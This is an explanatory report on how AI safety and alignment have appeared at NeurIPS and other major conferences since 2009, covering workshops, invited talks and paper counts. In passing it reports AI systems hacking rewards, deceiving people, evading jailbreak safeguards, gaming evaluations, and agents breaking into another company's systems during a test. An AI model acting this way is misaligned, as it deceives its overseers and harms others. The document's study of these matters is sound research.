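# What AI researchers say about safety and alignment at NeurIPS and other large conferences, and how it has changed

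## The conferences, the people who attend, and the terms they use

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) present much of their new work at a few large annual conferences. Since about 2009, some attendees have also argued about whether anyone can make advanced AI safe, whether that question is a real research problem, and how fast the field should move. Their views as a group are hard to determine because the conferences exist to judge technical papers, nobody takes a vote, and about seven times as many people attended in 2025 as in 2015.

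NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, began in 1987 and is the largest of these conferences. The others most relevant here are ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning), ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) and AAAI (the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence). AAAI covers all of AI, while the other three focus on machine learning, in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) counted the research papers at these four conferences and a fifth, IJCAI (the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence). The total rose from 1,206 in 2014, when IJCAI did not meet, to 12,026 in 2024. NeurIPS published 4,035 of the 2024 papers, ICML 2,610, AAAI 2,331 and ICLR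 2,260.

### How work reaches the programme

All four conferences review papers in much the same way. At NeurIPS, a team submits a paper of up to nine pages with the authors' names removed. Reviewers, many of whom have also submitted papers, bid for the ones they would like to read and write their reports without knowing who wrote them. The authors reply in writing. The reviewers then discuss the replies with an area chair, a researcher in charge of a batch of papers, and the area chairs make the decisions with the senior area chairs above them. These rules are in the main track handbook of NeurIPS (2026).

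In 2025, NeurIPS had 21,921 reviewers for 21,575 submissions and accepted 5,290, about one in four, according to its fact sheet (NeurIPS, 2025). Nearly all accepted work is presented as a poster, with an author standing beside a large printed sheet and explaining it to whoever stops. The 2025 programme included only 87 talks on papers.

NeurIPS asks reviewers to concentrate on scientific content and clarity, so they can recommend a safety paper they think is sound without sharing the worry behind it. The programme is therefore a limited guide to researchers' opinions. Reviewers can also flag a submission for a separate ethics committee, which comments on it but cannot reject it. Only the programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds, and they do so only in extreme cases.

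The process is also slow. According to the NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines, the main review period for the meeting that opens in Sydney on 6 December 2026 ran from 29 May to 25 June. The views an author held about AI while writing are at least half a year old by the time the poster goes up.

The peer-reviewed research papers form the main track. In 2025 NeurIPS added a track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting a technical result. AI World, which maps where NeurIPS authors work, took this as a sign of more room for critical assessment of AI's effects on society. Position papers come closest to a direct record of opinion, so it matters somewhat that in 2026 the track's chairs enforced a rule that people, not AI systems, must write most of the text. The June newsletter of NeurIPS (2026) announced that the chairs had checked the submissions with help from the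 company Pangram and decided to reject 178 of them (18.4 per cent) without review. For another 123, the chairs asked for evidence of substantial human work.

A workshop is a smaller meeting on one subject, proposed and run by volunteers. NeurIPS (2026) received 477 workshop proposals for this year's meeting and accepted 102. The selectors considered reviewers' opinions of each proposal but also tried to balance research areas. The number of workshops on a subject therefore depends on how many people offered to run one and how much room the selectors left for it. Each workshop that takes papers issues its own call for them. NeurIPS lets authors later submit a paper from an informal workshop to the main track, so adding workshop and main-track papers together would count some work twice.

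The organisers choose the invited speakers, six in 2025 and 13 across three sites in 2026, who speak on subjects from reinforcement learning and mathematics to the social and environmental effects of AI, according to the October newsletter of NeurIPS (2026). Their choices are good evidence of what they thought worth hearing, but weak evidence of what the audience believed. The official programme also includes socials, which are informal gatherings, and affinity events, which bring together groups such as Black in AI and Queer in AI. There is also a trade exposition, which had 20 demonstrations and 19 talks or panels in 2025.

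Outsiders also arrange private dinners, parties and day-long meetings nearby because so many researchers are in town. NeurIPS (2025) warned on its front page that it does not authorise or endorse any event not listed on its site. What people say at a private meeting on AI safety is evidence about those who attended, not about what the conference chose to put on.

### Who comes

The figures below show how NeurIPS has grown. The attendance figures are official. The paper counts up to 2024 come from Coakley and colleagues and cover the main track, while the last count is the official number of accepted submissions.

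| Year | Place | Attendance | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Montreal | 2,581 | 411 |
| 2015 | Montreal | 3,852 | 403 |
| 2019 | Vancouver | 13,000 | 1,428 |
| 2020 | online | 22,823 | 1,898 |
| 2022 | New Orleans | 15,390 | 2,671 |
| 2024 | Vancouver | 19,756 | 4,035 |
| 2025 | San Diego and Mexico City | about 26,382 | 5,290 |

The figure of 24,500 sometimes given for the whole 2025 conference is the approximate count for San Diego alone. NeurIPS also reports 463 people in Mexico City and 2,366 online. The three counts add up to about 950 more than the stated total, a difference too small to matter here.

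Because of turnover, a poll in 2025 could give a very different result from one in 2015 even if nobody had changed their mind. If all 3,852 people who attended in 2015 had come back in 2025, they would have made up less than 15 per cent of attendees. Newcomers may hold different views, or may have entered the field after chatbots had made AI safety an ordinary subject.

Places at NeurIPS are limited. For the 2026 conference, NeurIPS (2026) guaranteed one registration for each accepted paper in the core tracks and reserved one for each accepted contribution to the workshops and several smaller tracks. The rest were open to co-authors and the general public, first come, first served, with a waiting list. The conference also meets at three sites for the first time, in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris, so an in-person poll in Sydney will miss attendees at the other two. Who may submit also depends partly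 on the law. In March 2026 NeurIPS published a rule that barred researchers at institutions on a broad US sanctions list. After Chinese scientific societies called for a boycott, it apologised on 27 March and narrowed the wording, as The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) and Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* (2026) both report.

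### Universities, companies and product teams

The phrase "AI researchers" covers people in quite different jobs. University researchers are professors, postdoctoral fellows and students. Company researchers in the laboratories of firms such as Google DeepMind also publish, and they send papers to the same conferences. Product teams are the engineers, designers and managers who build, release and maintain what the company sells, and most of their work never becomes a paper. A survey of conference authors includes university and company researchers, but it includes members of product teams only if they have published.

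Many researchers hold university and company posts at the same time. Three of the six invited speakers at NeurIPS in 2025 did: Kyunghyun Cho at New York University and Genentech, Yejin Choi at Stanford and Nvidia, and Richard Sutton at the University of Alberta and Keen Technologies. The arrangement is common enough that the NeurIPS handbook has rules for it. Authors must list every affiliation of the past three years, including consulting that took as little as a fifth of their time, and must disclose part-time company jobs when a paper is accepted. Anyone comparing academic and industry views on safety has to decide how to classify these researchers.

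Bibliometric studies measure company presence by counting papers with at least one company author. This is a generous measure, since a paper by nine academics and one Google engineer counts as a company paper. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) found that the share of such papers rose at all ten of the major AI conferences it covered. Before 2012, companies had about the same presence at AI conferences as at other computer science conferences. The rise came after that year's ImageNet contest, when a neural network won an image-recognition competition by a wide margin.

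The newest count suggests that the rise has partly reversed. Coakley and colleagues used a language model to classify the affiliations on 52,328 empirical papers from 2014 to 2024, and a manual check of 160 papers found it 95.6 per cent accurate on this question. The company share peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has dropped noticeably since, though it was still higher at the end of the period than at the start. The five conferences published more than three times as many papers in 2024 as in 2018, so the number of company papers would have grown even if their share had halved.

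Firm percentages are harder to find, and the older ones disagree. *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision* (2021) collected several informal counts, which put industry's share at 20 to 25 per cent of ICML papers in 2017, 45 per cent in 2018, and 22.2 per cent of ICML and NeurIPS papers together in 2019. These swings probably reflect different counting methods rather than real changes in company presence. A steadier figure comes from the neighbouring field of language processing, where *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found a company author on 27.65 per cent of papers over the whole period, with a peak of 36 per cent in 2022. Only 2.68 per cent of papers had company authors alone, so roughly nine in ten company papers had a co-author from outside industry.

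Coakley and colleagues tentatively attribute the recent decline to AI becoming more profitable, which may have made companies reluctant to publish the work closest to their products. The work they still submit may be essentially academic research. If so, the company researchers at the poster sessions have become less typical of their employers, and their opinions are a poorer guide to what product teams think than they would have been in 2018.

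### The terms, with one example

Suppose a telephone company builds an AI assistant for its complaints desk and trains it to close as many complaints as possible. Customers who receive a long form tend to give up, so the assistant learns to send the form to everyone. It closes more complaints, as it was trained to, without doing what the company wanted.

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, not merely what they literally specified.

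*AI safety* is a wider term that covers research and practice meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whatever the cause. If the company corrects the assistant's target but leaves a flaw that lets a thief read customers' bank details, it has a safety problem that has little to do with alignment.

*AI ethics* deals with harms to people and groups, such as bias, loss of privacy and unequal power. Someone in this field might ask whether the assistant is harder to use for customers who write poor English, and whether customers had a say in dealing with a machine.

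*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. *Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. The argument connecting these terms starts from the complaints desk example, where a badly specified target annoys some customers and takes a week to fix. The same kind of mistake might be impossible to fix in a system that could outplan the people trying to correct it. Researchers disagree about nearly every step between these two cases, including whether the second can arise at all.

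Few people at a conference distinguish the terms this carefully. The "safety" entry in the NeurIPS code of ethics covers whether a technology could foreseeably harm, injure or kill people through its direct application, side effects or misuse. Discrimination, surveillance, and bias and fairness have separate entries, but loss of human control has none. A researcher who calls safety important may be thinking of a faulty medical device, an unfair lending model or human extinction, so the wording of a survey question can matter as much as the resulting percentage.

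### What each kind of evidence can answer

Conference programmes show when organisers considered a subject respectable enough to schedule a session on it. Accepted papers show what people spent their time on. Impact statements, which NeurIPS required in 2020, show what authors wrote about the consequences of their work when they had to write something. Neither the papers nor the statements show how many researchers are worried.

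Surveys of conference authors provide numbers, and some repeat the same questions over several years. They come closest to measuring a change in opinion, but people who don't reply may think differently from those who do, and the answers are sensitive to phrasing. Other surveys collect respondents' reasons, which can help explain why two people with the same training reach opposite conclusions about risk. Interviews explore one person's reasoning in more depth but cover few people. A hallway poll is quick and inexpensive, but it records only the views of people willing to stop.

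Open letters show only who was willing to publicly sign a text that, in most cases, somebody else had written. A missing signature is hard to interpret, since a researcher may disagree with the letter, dislike one sentence of it, work for an employer who would object, or never have seen it. Product teams are the hardest group to study by any of these methods, because a sample drawn from conference papers leaves most of them out.

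## Talks, workshops and separate meetings, 2009 to 2026

### The AAAI panel of 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of AAAI, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI asked it to study scientists' and the public's anxieties about the subject, and to report on the anxieties' "myths and potential realities". Horvitz and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired the panel. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 names, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Barbara Grosz and Tom Dietterich. After several months of calls and emails, the panel met at Asilomar in California at the end of February 2009.

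The panel reviewed earlier writing on the "intelligence explosion", the idea that computers will one day design computers more intelligent than themselves. Its interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), described "overall skepticism" about this prospect, a "coming singularity", and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. One subgroup suggested that AI scientists tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were and explain why researchers felt comfortable.

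The panel nevertheless agreed that more research on how to understand and verify what complex systems might do would be valuable, because it would reduce unexpected outcomes. Some members also wanted "intelligence explosion" defined more precisely, so that researchers could work out how likely each version was.

The interim report has two weaknesses as evidence of what researchers believed. Horvitz and Selman gave no count of who held which view, so a reader cannot tell how many panellists dissented. They also recommended sharing the scientists' reasons for comfort, but did not set those reasons out. The closest they came was a comparison with the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA, held when biologists had just learned to modify genetic material and a moratorium on some of the research was in force. AI, by contrast, had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its own researchers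 openly called the pace somewhat disappointing.

Selman later reported that faster progress had disturbed this calm. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides written about five years after the panel, he recalled a general feeling in 2009 that the field needed careful study but no urgent action, and that warnings from outside AI were too alarmist. He then described a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, which he attributed mainly to machine perception finally starting to work. This is one well-placed researcher's impression, not a survey finding, but the timing fits neural networks' success in the 2012 ImageNet contest.

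The panel's other two subgroups worked on nearer-term problems that are still relevant today. One considered whether criminals or hostile governments might build malware that learned about its victims from many sources and then acted in secret. The chairs knew of no such case at the time. The other asked who would be liable when an autonomous system made a serious mistake, such as choosing the wrong medical treatment or military target. It also discussed machines that appear to care about people but have no feelings.

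IJCAI (2009) gave the panel an hour of its programme in Pasadena that July. Six members spoke, and Horvitz and Selman moderated. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced the project of that name, a long-running series of assessments based at Stanford University, back to the panel.

### Safety reaches the NIPS programme

NeurIPS (abbreviated NIPS until 2018) approached the subject through AI's effects on society. At its December 2015 meeting in Montreal, Michael Osborne, Adrian Weller and Murray Shanahan ran a symposium called "Algorithms Among Us". In their announcement, they named privacy, military robotics, employment and liability as the main concerns, and urged researchers to join the public debate so that machine learning would not become a victim of it, as genetic engineering had. The AAAI panel had also worried about public opinion, but responded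 mostly with reassurance.

Workshops in the next two years came closer to alignment as the term is used here. "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", held at the 2016 meeting in Barcelona, was about when users can expect a system that has performed well so far to keep doing so. The organisers, who included Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jacob Steinhardt, gave self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants as examples. They also asked how to build systems safely on a scale at which people could no longer monitor them. The AAAI panel had made a similar request for ways to verify a system's behaviour, but the workshop's organisers were younger researchers who meant to do the work themselves.

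Hadfield-Menell and Steinhardt also helped organise the workshop "Aligned Artificial Intelligence" at Long Beach in 2017. In the announcement, the organisers cited programs that had found ways to "hack" their reward, scoring well on the training measure without doing the task. This fault had already appeared in ordinary experiments, so the organisers did not need to assume anything about superhuman machines. That probably made the subject easier to propose at a technical conference than the intelligence explosion.

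Ali Rahimi of Google made a different complaint to a much larger audience at Long Beach, where he accepted the Test of Time award for a 2007 paper he wrote with Benjamin Recht. The award honours a paper from about a decade earlier that has proved its worth. Rahimi used much of his speech to argue that machine learning had become alchemy. Alchemists had made real discoveries, he said, in areas such as glass-making and dyeing, but their theories were wrong. Machine learning researchers likewise often got good results by trial and error without knowing why a method worked. He described an engineer whose system broke after a colleague changed how the underlying software rounded numbers. He said alchemy might be good enough for sharing photographs, but researchers were now building systems that affected health care and public debate.

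Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, replied soon afterwards in a Facebook post, calling the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that useful inventions often come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous, because a preference for methods with tidy theories had, by his account, led the field to abandon neural networks for more than ten years despite good evidence that they worked. He said that anyone unhappy with the theory should help to improve it.

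Rahimi and LeCun disagreed about how well anybody needs to understand a system before other people depend on it, not about extinction or even alignment. LeCun's historical examples are a sound argument against waiting for a complete theory. They are less reassuring about safety, since steam boilers exploded and killed people for decades while engineers learned to build them properly.

The speech is also weak evidence of what the NIPS organisers wanted to discuss, because the award committee had picked a ten-year-old paper on a fast approximation method, and Rahimi decided what to say when he collected the prize.

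### From one workshop on safety to many

Safety then spread to the other conferences. ICLR had a workshop on safe machine learning in 2019, and AAAI began an annual one, SafeAI, in the same year. At NeurIPS in 2022, Dan Hendrycks, Victoria Krakovna, Dawn Song, Jacob Steinhardt and Nicholas Carlini ran the Workshop on Machine Learning Safety. They treated safety as a research field with four parts:

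- robustness, which is about systems that cope with unusual or hostile input;
- monitoring, which is about detecting faults and hidden behaviour;
- alignment;
- the wider setting in which people use AI, including its effect on computer security.

The workshop took place in December, a few days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. But the organisers had proposed it months earlier, before chatbots made AI safety familiar to the general public.

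They offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for authors who best explained how their work related to existential risk. The second half makes it harder to infer researchers' opinions from the papers, because it gave even a researcher who had never worried about human extinction a financial reason to write a thoughtful paragraph about it. The prizes may still have changed what people were willing to discuss in print, which was presumably the purpose.

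After 2022 the workshops became more numerous and more specialised. NeurIPS had one on socially responsible language modelling in 2023, and in 2024 it had workshops on safe generative AI, trustworthy agents, and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. ICML held workshops on "the next generation of AI safety" in 2024 and technical AI governance in 2025, and ICLR held one on alignment between people and AI in 2025. Organisers could now propose a session on one part of safety without having to argue that safety belonged at the conference.

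It is hard to infer a trend in opinion from this growth. People were proposing more workshops on every topic, and "safety" had widened to include faulty medical advice and leaked personal data. The word was also fashionable, which gave organisers good reason to use it. It is fairly clear, though, that by 2024 a student could present a paper on misaligned agents at an official session of any of the three machine learning conferences, to people who worked on the same problem.

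### The Alignment Workshops

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, runs the Alignment Workshops, a series of meetings separate from the official conference programmes. The event page, *San Diego Alignment Workshop*, lists earlier meetings in San Francisco, New Orleans, Vienna, the San Francisco Bay Area and Singapore. The New Orleans meeting was timed to NeurIPS in 2023, the Vienna meeting to ICML in 2024 and the Singapore meeting to ICLR in 2025. The two in the San Francisco area were not timed to a conference.

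The San Diego meeting took place on 1 and 2 December 2025, just before NeurIPS opened in the same city. FAR.AI Staff (2025), in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, put attendance at over 300. The subjects included:

- the evaluation of models, and ways to keep control of systems that may not be trustworthy;
- interpretability, which is the attempt to work out what happens inside a model;
- security and privacy;
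- governance and democracy.

There was also a conversation with Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, and a panel of people who fund alignment research.

The speakers' employers offer some evidence on whether such meetings show that the field has accepted alignment or that alignment researchers have separated from it. The programme had 32 individual talks, including the opening remarks. The speakers divide as follows, according to the affiliations FAR.AI gives.

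| Speaker's affiliation | Talks |
|---|---|
| University only | 14 |
| Company that builds AI (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta) | 7 |
| Non-profit or other independent organisation | 5 |
| UK AI Security Institute, a government body | 4 |
| University together with an independent organisation | 2 |

The speakers can fairly be called insiders in the field. People with posts at universities such as Stanford, Peking University and the Technion in Israel gave half of the talks. Some speakers had helped to run the large conferences. Yoshua Bengio, who gave the keynote, was a general chair of NIPS in 2009, and Kamalika Chaudhuri of Meta was a programme chair of ICML in 2019. Dawn Song had helped to organise the official safety workshop of 2022.

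The workshop's guests were nonetheless a small, selected group. Even if all of them stayed on for NeurIPS, they made up little more than one per cent of the crowd in San Diego. A committee of Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, Adam Kalai, Divya Siddarth, Roger Grosse and Atoosa Kasirzadeh planned the programme. Anyone who wants to attend a future meeting can submit an expression of interest, which suggests that FAR.AI decides who gets in. In its programme and its account of the event, FAR.AI does not explain how it decides or say who paid.

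The meeting also started from different assumptions than NeurIPS next door. FAR.AI described its purpose as confronting evidence that leading models already deceive people, give way to jailbreaks (prompts that get round their safeguards), pose a sabotage risk, and game the tests meant to evaluate them. Researchers who think this evidence is weak had less reason to spend two days there. The talks are therefore good evidence of what concerned specialists were working on and of their ability to attract respected colleagues, but not of how many people at NeurIPS shared their concern.

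The meetings look more like those of a specialist society within the field than a breakaway from it. The organisers chose times when their guests would already be in town, and they put recordings of the talks online. Holding a separate event is also practical, because it can include officials and funders who don't submit papers, and it doesn't have to compete with many other workshops for a room.

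The Curve, an annual gathering in Berkeley, is a clearer case of separation because it has no link to an academic conference. The Golden Gate Institute for AI invites a few hundred people, including researchers, laboratory executives, safety activists, politicians and journalists. In *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, Pariser (2026) wrote that people seemed friendly, but he sensed "fear and dread bordering on panic" underneath. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. One laboratory leader at The Curve said the incident had made him substantially more concerned that the companies would lose control.

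Pariser added that he saw only a small part of the event and that his own interests shaped what he noticed. Much of the discussion took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it, so nobody can check how many of the frightened people were researchers with papers at the main conferences. His account shows that some of the people closest to the leading companies were seriously alarmed in 2026. But the mood among activists and executives who had come to talk about AI risk is a bad basis for a claim about the machine learning field as a whole.

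### The main stage in 2025 and 2026

The invited talks reach far more people than any workshop. NeurIPS (2025) scheduled two talks for 3 December about where AI was heading, and neither speaker thought the industry had its priorities right.

Richard Sutton, who had shared the 2024 Turing Award, is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial, error and reward. He complained that AI had become a huge industry and "to an extent it has lost its way". He wanted researchers to return to agents that keep learning for as long as they run, build models of the world and plan with them, and form their own high-level knowledge. By contrast, the language models behind today's chatbots do most of their learning before release.

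Sutton framed this as a question about intelligence rather than safety, but his programme would also affect safety. A company that tests a model before release assumes that customers will get roughly the system it tested. If the system keeps learning after release, that assumption becomes less reliable over time.

Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist at Princeton University, addressed the danger directly in her keynote, "Are We Having the Wrong AI Nightmares?" Princeton University's *Zeynep Tufekci Delivers Keynote Address at neurIPS 2025 in San Diego, CA* (2025) puts the audience at nearly 10,000. That would be about two in five of the people at the San Diego site, and more than thirty times the attendance of the Alignment Workshop.

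Tufekci argued, according to NeurIPS's summary before the event, that a focus on AGI or superintelligence distracts from a nearer problem. "Artificial Good-Enough Intelligence" could cause chaos and destruction long before AGI arrived, if it ever did. The danger is that it makes things people can already do, and want to do, cheap, fast and easy on a large scale. Many social arrangements depend on such things being difficult. A long, well-informed letter to a council used to be decent evidence that a resident had spent an evening on it, and a thousand such letters suggested a thousand annoyed residents. Once a program can write all of them in a minute, the council loses a way of telling what people think. Tufekci's list of what existing AI can undermine includes proof of effort, authenticity, sincerity and "even humanity".

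The first part of the argument, that cheaply produced imitations do damage, is the stronger one because it doesn't depend on future inventions. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible and someone who expects it next year can both accept it. The second part, that concern about AGI is the wrong nightmare, requires believing either that AGI is unlikely or far away, or that attention to it comes at the expense of attention to present harms. The fact that fake letters are cheap to produce is no evidence either way about whether people could control a much more capable system.

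Tufekci's argument resembles that of the 2009 AAAI panel. Both wanted people to stop dwelling on radical outcomes and turn to problems they could do something about, and both gave loss of control a low priority. But the panel was advising a nervous public to have more confidence in AI, while Tufekci was telling thousands of AI researchers that their existing work could already do great harm.

Two of the other four invited speakers focused on the limits of current systems. Yejin Choi described "jagged intelligence", in which models do well on benchmarks but fail unpredictably elsewhere. She also said that scientific understanding of AI had not kept up with the engineering, a point Rahimi had made more harshly eight years before. Melanie Mitchell proposed using methods from the study of children and animals to test what language models can do, because models that beat people on tests still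 made strange mistakes on real tasks. Kyunghyun Cho spoke about how researchers find problems to work on, and Andrew Saxe presented mathematics about how deep networks learn.

NeurIPS listed no talk in 2025 on existential risk or on how to align a highly capable system. Three or four of the six speakers, depending on how one counts, doubted some part of the industry's current direction. Their talks don't show whether most attendees had the same doubts. Applause for Tufekci wouldn't show that either, since people can enjoy a provocative talk and still disagree with it.

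ICML made a similar choice for 2026. One of its invited speakers is Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and co-author of the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. The essay treats AI as a technology like electricity or the internet that will change society greatly, but over decades, so institutions will have time to adapt. It rejects the view of AI as a potential superintelligence that needs emergency measures. In two successive years, a major machine learning conference gave one of its most prominent places to a critic of the AGI debate. The organisers of both conferences evidently thought the debate was too important to ignore.

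### The programme for NeurIPS 2026

Of the 13 invited speakers at NeurIPS 2026, six will talk in Sydney, four in Paris and three in Atlanta. According to the conference's preview, the Sydney talks will emphasize scientific discovery and industrial uses. The Paris talks will emphasize mathematical foundations, explainability and climate, and the Atlanta talks will emphasize robotics, structured data and the effects of AI on communities and energy systems. The preview does not list safety or alignment as a theme, although speakers may well bring them up.

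The workshops are a better place to look for them. The 102 that NeurIPS accepted are a good guide to what researchers now offer to organise, and a reader can sort them roughly by title.

| Subject in the title | Number | Workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, security or alignment | 6 | Agents in the Wild; Dynamic Alignment in Human-AI Coupled Systems; Foundations of Language Model Security; PALM (personalised, aligned memory); Secure and Trustworthy Quantum Machine Learning; Child Safety in AI |
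| Interpretability | 4 | Interpretability as a Science; Interpreting Agent Behavior; Interpretability for Discovery; XAI4Science |
| Evaluation or verification of AI systems | 5 | Trustworthy AI Evaluation; Who Verifies the Agents?; Can We Trust the Judge?; Evaluation of Interactive Agents; Grounded User Simulation |

The narrow count is six workshops, or about 6 per cent. Adding the other two rows brings it to 15, and a more generous reader could add privacy, verifiable computer code and several medical workshops about reliability. A stricter reader would remove some of the first six. Child safety and the security of quantum machine learning are important subjects, but most people don't have them in mind when they argue about whether humanity can keep control of AI. Anyone claiming that safety has doubled or halved at NeurIPS would need to apply the same sorting rule to every year, and the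 rule would have to account for changes in what people call their work.

No title mentions AGI, superintelligence or existential risk. The word "extinction" appears once, in "AI & Science: Evolution or Extinction?", an Atlanta workshop on AI and science.

Agents are far more prominent, with "agent" or "agentic" appearing in 22 of the titles, more than a fifth of the total. These workshops cover systems that act on a user's behalf in fields from drug design to office work. One in Sydney is about agents that manage other agents. Another, "Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond", is the third in its series. Others also share Sutton's wish for agents that keep learning, since four titles contain "continual" and a fifth refers to "continually-adapting" systems. The growth of agent research gives safety workshops more to study, and it means that far more people are building agents than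 are meeting to discuss their safety.

The selection process partly explains what is on the list. NeurIPS invited 1,021 experienced reviewers to assess the proposals and recruited 353, with at least two assigned to each proposal. Unlike the reviewers of papers, they considered the quality of the organisers and speakers as well as the possible impact of the subject. A new rule also stopped anyone from being an organiser on more than two proposals, which makes it harder for a few people to fill the programme with their favourite subject. These rules make the list a better sample of organised interest, but it still leaves out researchers who worry about AI and don't want to spend months organising a workshop.

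In its 2009 report, the AAAI panel discussed computers that design better computers mainly as an idea from futurists and science fiction, and suggested telling the public not to worry. In 2026, NeurIPS has a day-long workshop in Sydney on autonomous machine learning research, which means AI systems that carry out research on AI, alongside workshops on robot learning and power grids.

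## What accepted papers and impact statements say about safety

Accepted papers are a better measure of interest in safety than workshop titles, because there are thousands each year and a researcher can apply one definition to all of them. Authors also discuss in their papers the harm their work might do, and in 2020 NeurIPS required every author to do so.

### The growth of safety papers

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) is the newest count and covers 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted for their main tracks between 2020 and 2025. Seven are large conferences on machine learning and language processing, including NeurIPS, and the other three specialise in ethics and society. Silva and Oduro used a language model to sort the papers by title and abstract into four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. A model then reread the safety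 and ethics papers and discarded any that treated safety or ethics as a side note.

Silva and Oduro defined safety narrowly, as work that aligns, interprets or secures very capable AI to prevent misuse, catastrophes, and systems that pursue the wrong goals or escape human control. The results by year are as follows.

| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 0.5% |
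| 2021 and 2022 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

Ethics papers made up roughly 5 to 7 per cent of the total throughout, and safety overtook them in 2025.

The labels are good enough to support the trend. A model from a different company relabelled samples of the papers, and the two models agreed on whether to keep a paper in 98 per cent of cases. They agreed on whether the concern was central to the paper in 85 per cent, but skipping this second round of labelling raises the yearly shares by only 1.5 to 2 percentage points and leaves the shape of the curve the same.

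Growing alarm is only one possible reason for the rise. In 2020 more than half of the safety papers were about understanding how models work. By 2025 that had fallen to a third, and 60 per cent were about attacking, defending or constraining models, or testing them for threats. Silva and Oduro link this change to the spread of chat models, which gave researchers something new to experiment on. A doctoral student who wants to publish can now try to break a chatbot's safeguards on an ordinary university budget, whether or not they worry about the future of humanity.

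Three topics account for 72 per cent of the safety papers: interpretability (761 papers), red teaming (422) and alignment training (398), which adjusts a model's behaviour towards what people want. By contrast, only 28 papers in six years had one of the following as their main topic:

- scheming and deception by AI systems (14);
- tests for dangerous capabilities (11);
- methods of controlling a system that may be untrustworthy (2);
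- biological risk (1).

Silva and Oduro overstate their finding when they conclude that the catastrophic risks the field cites in making its case to the public are almost absent from its peer-reviewed research. The model that classified the papers gave each one a single main topic, so a method for training models not to deceive people could be counted under alignment training. Another 113 papers are about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that do work their supervisors can't easily check, which is closely tied to the worry about losing control of AI. The count also leaves out workshops, preprints and company reports. Still, few main-track papers are mainly about AI systems that scheme.

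### How the definition decides the result

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of statistics from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), shows quite a different trend. It searched accepted papers at six conferences for keywords related to "responsible AI", a category that includes privacy, fairness, transparency, and security and safety, and found 1,521 papers in 2025. At NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI, these made up about 8 per cent of accepted papers, a share the report describes as flat since 2019.

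Even counted separately from the rest of this category, security and safety papers grew only slightly as a share of all papers. The compilers counted 168 in 2020 and 641 in 2025, or about 3 per cent and about 4 per cent of the papers that Silva and Oduro collected from the same six conferences. Silva and Oduro's own figures rise from 0.5 per cent to 6.4 per cent, so the keyword search found a larger share than they did at the beginning of the period and a smaller share at the end. This is probably because the two studies disagree about older work on robustness, which Silva and Oduro mostly put under reliability, and about interpretability, which the keyword search probably counts as transparency.

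A third study, Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), also used a language model to judge titles and abstracts, but its definition of safety included robustness and explainability in general. To compare the classifications directly, Silva and Oduro found 1,882 of its safety papers in the newer collection and checked how the first round of sorting had classified them.

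| Silva and Oduro's class for papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety | Share |
|---|---|
| General machine learning | 32.1% |
| Reliability and explanation | 31.0% |
| Safety | 27.3% |
| Ethics | 9.6% |

One study classified nearly three quarters of the other's safety papers as something else. The two studies agreed on 81 per cent of the ethics papers, so the discrepancy comes mostly from how they define "safety".

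Roytburg and Miller class a paper on helping a car's camera recognise a stop sign covered with stickers as safety research, because it makes a system robust. Silva and Oduro class the same paper as reliability research, because the system has one narrow task and nobody expects it to escape human control. Both choices are reasonable.

The share of research that concerns safety also depends on the total it is measured against. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, trained a model to find safety articles across the whole English-language research literature, using a deliberately broad definition. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 such articles between 2018 and 2023, only about 2 per cent of all AI research. Most AI research applies AI to something else, such as medical scans or crop yields, so a lower share than at NeurIPS is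 unsurprising.

The Atlantic reported that only 2 of 5,630 posters at NeurIPS in 2025 had "AGI" in the title. ICLR 2026 was of similar size, with 5,357 accepted papers (ICLR, 2026), and PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026) put 953 of the conference's posters under safety, alignment and jailbreaks. That count comes from one person's informal sorting, in which a poster could appear under several topics.

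| What counts | Where | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "AGI" in the title | NeurIPS 2025 | 0.04% |
| Very broad definition of safety (ETO) | All English-language AI research, 2018 to 2023 | about 2% |
| Narrow definition of safety (Silva and Oduro) | Ten conferences, 2025 | 6.4% |
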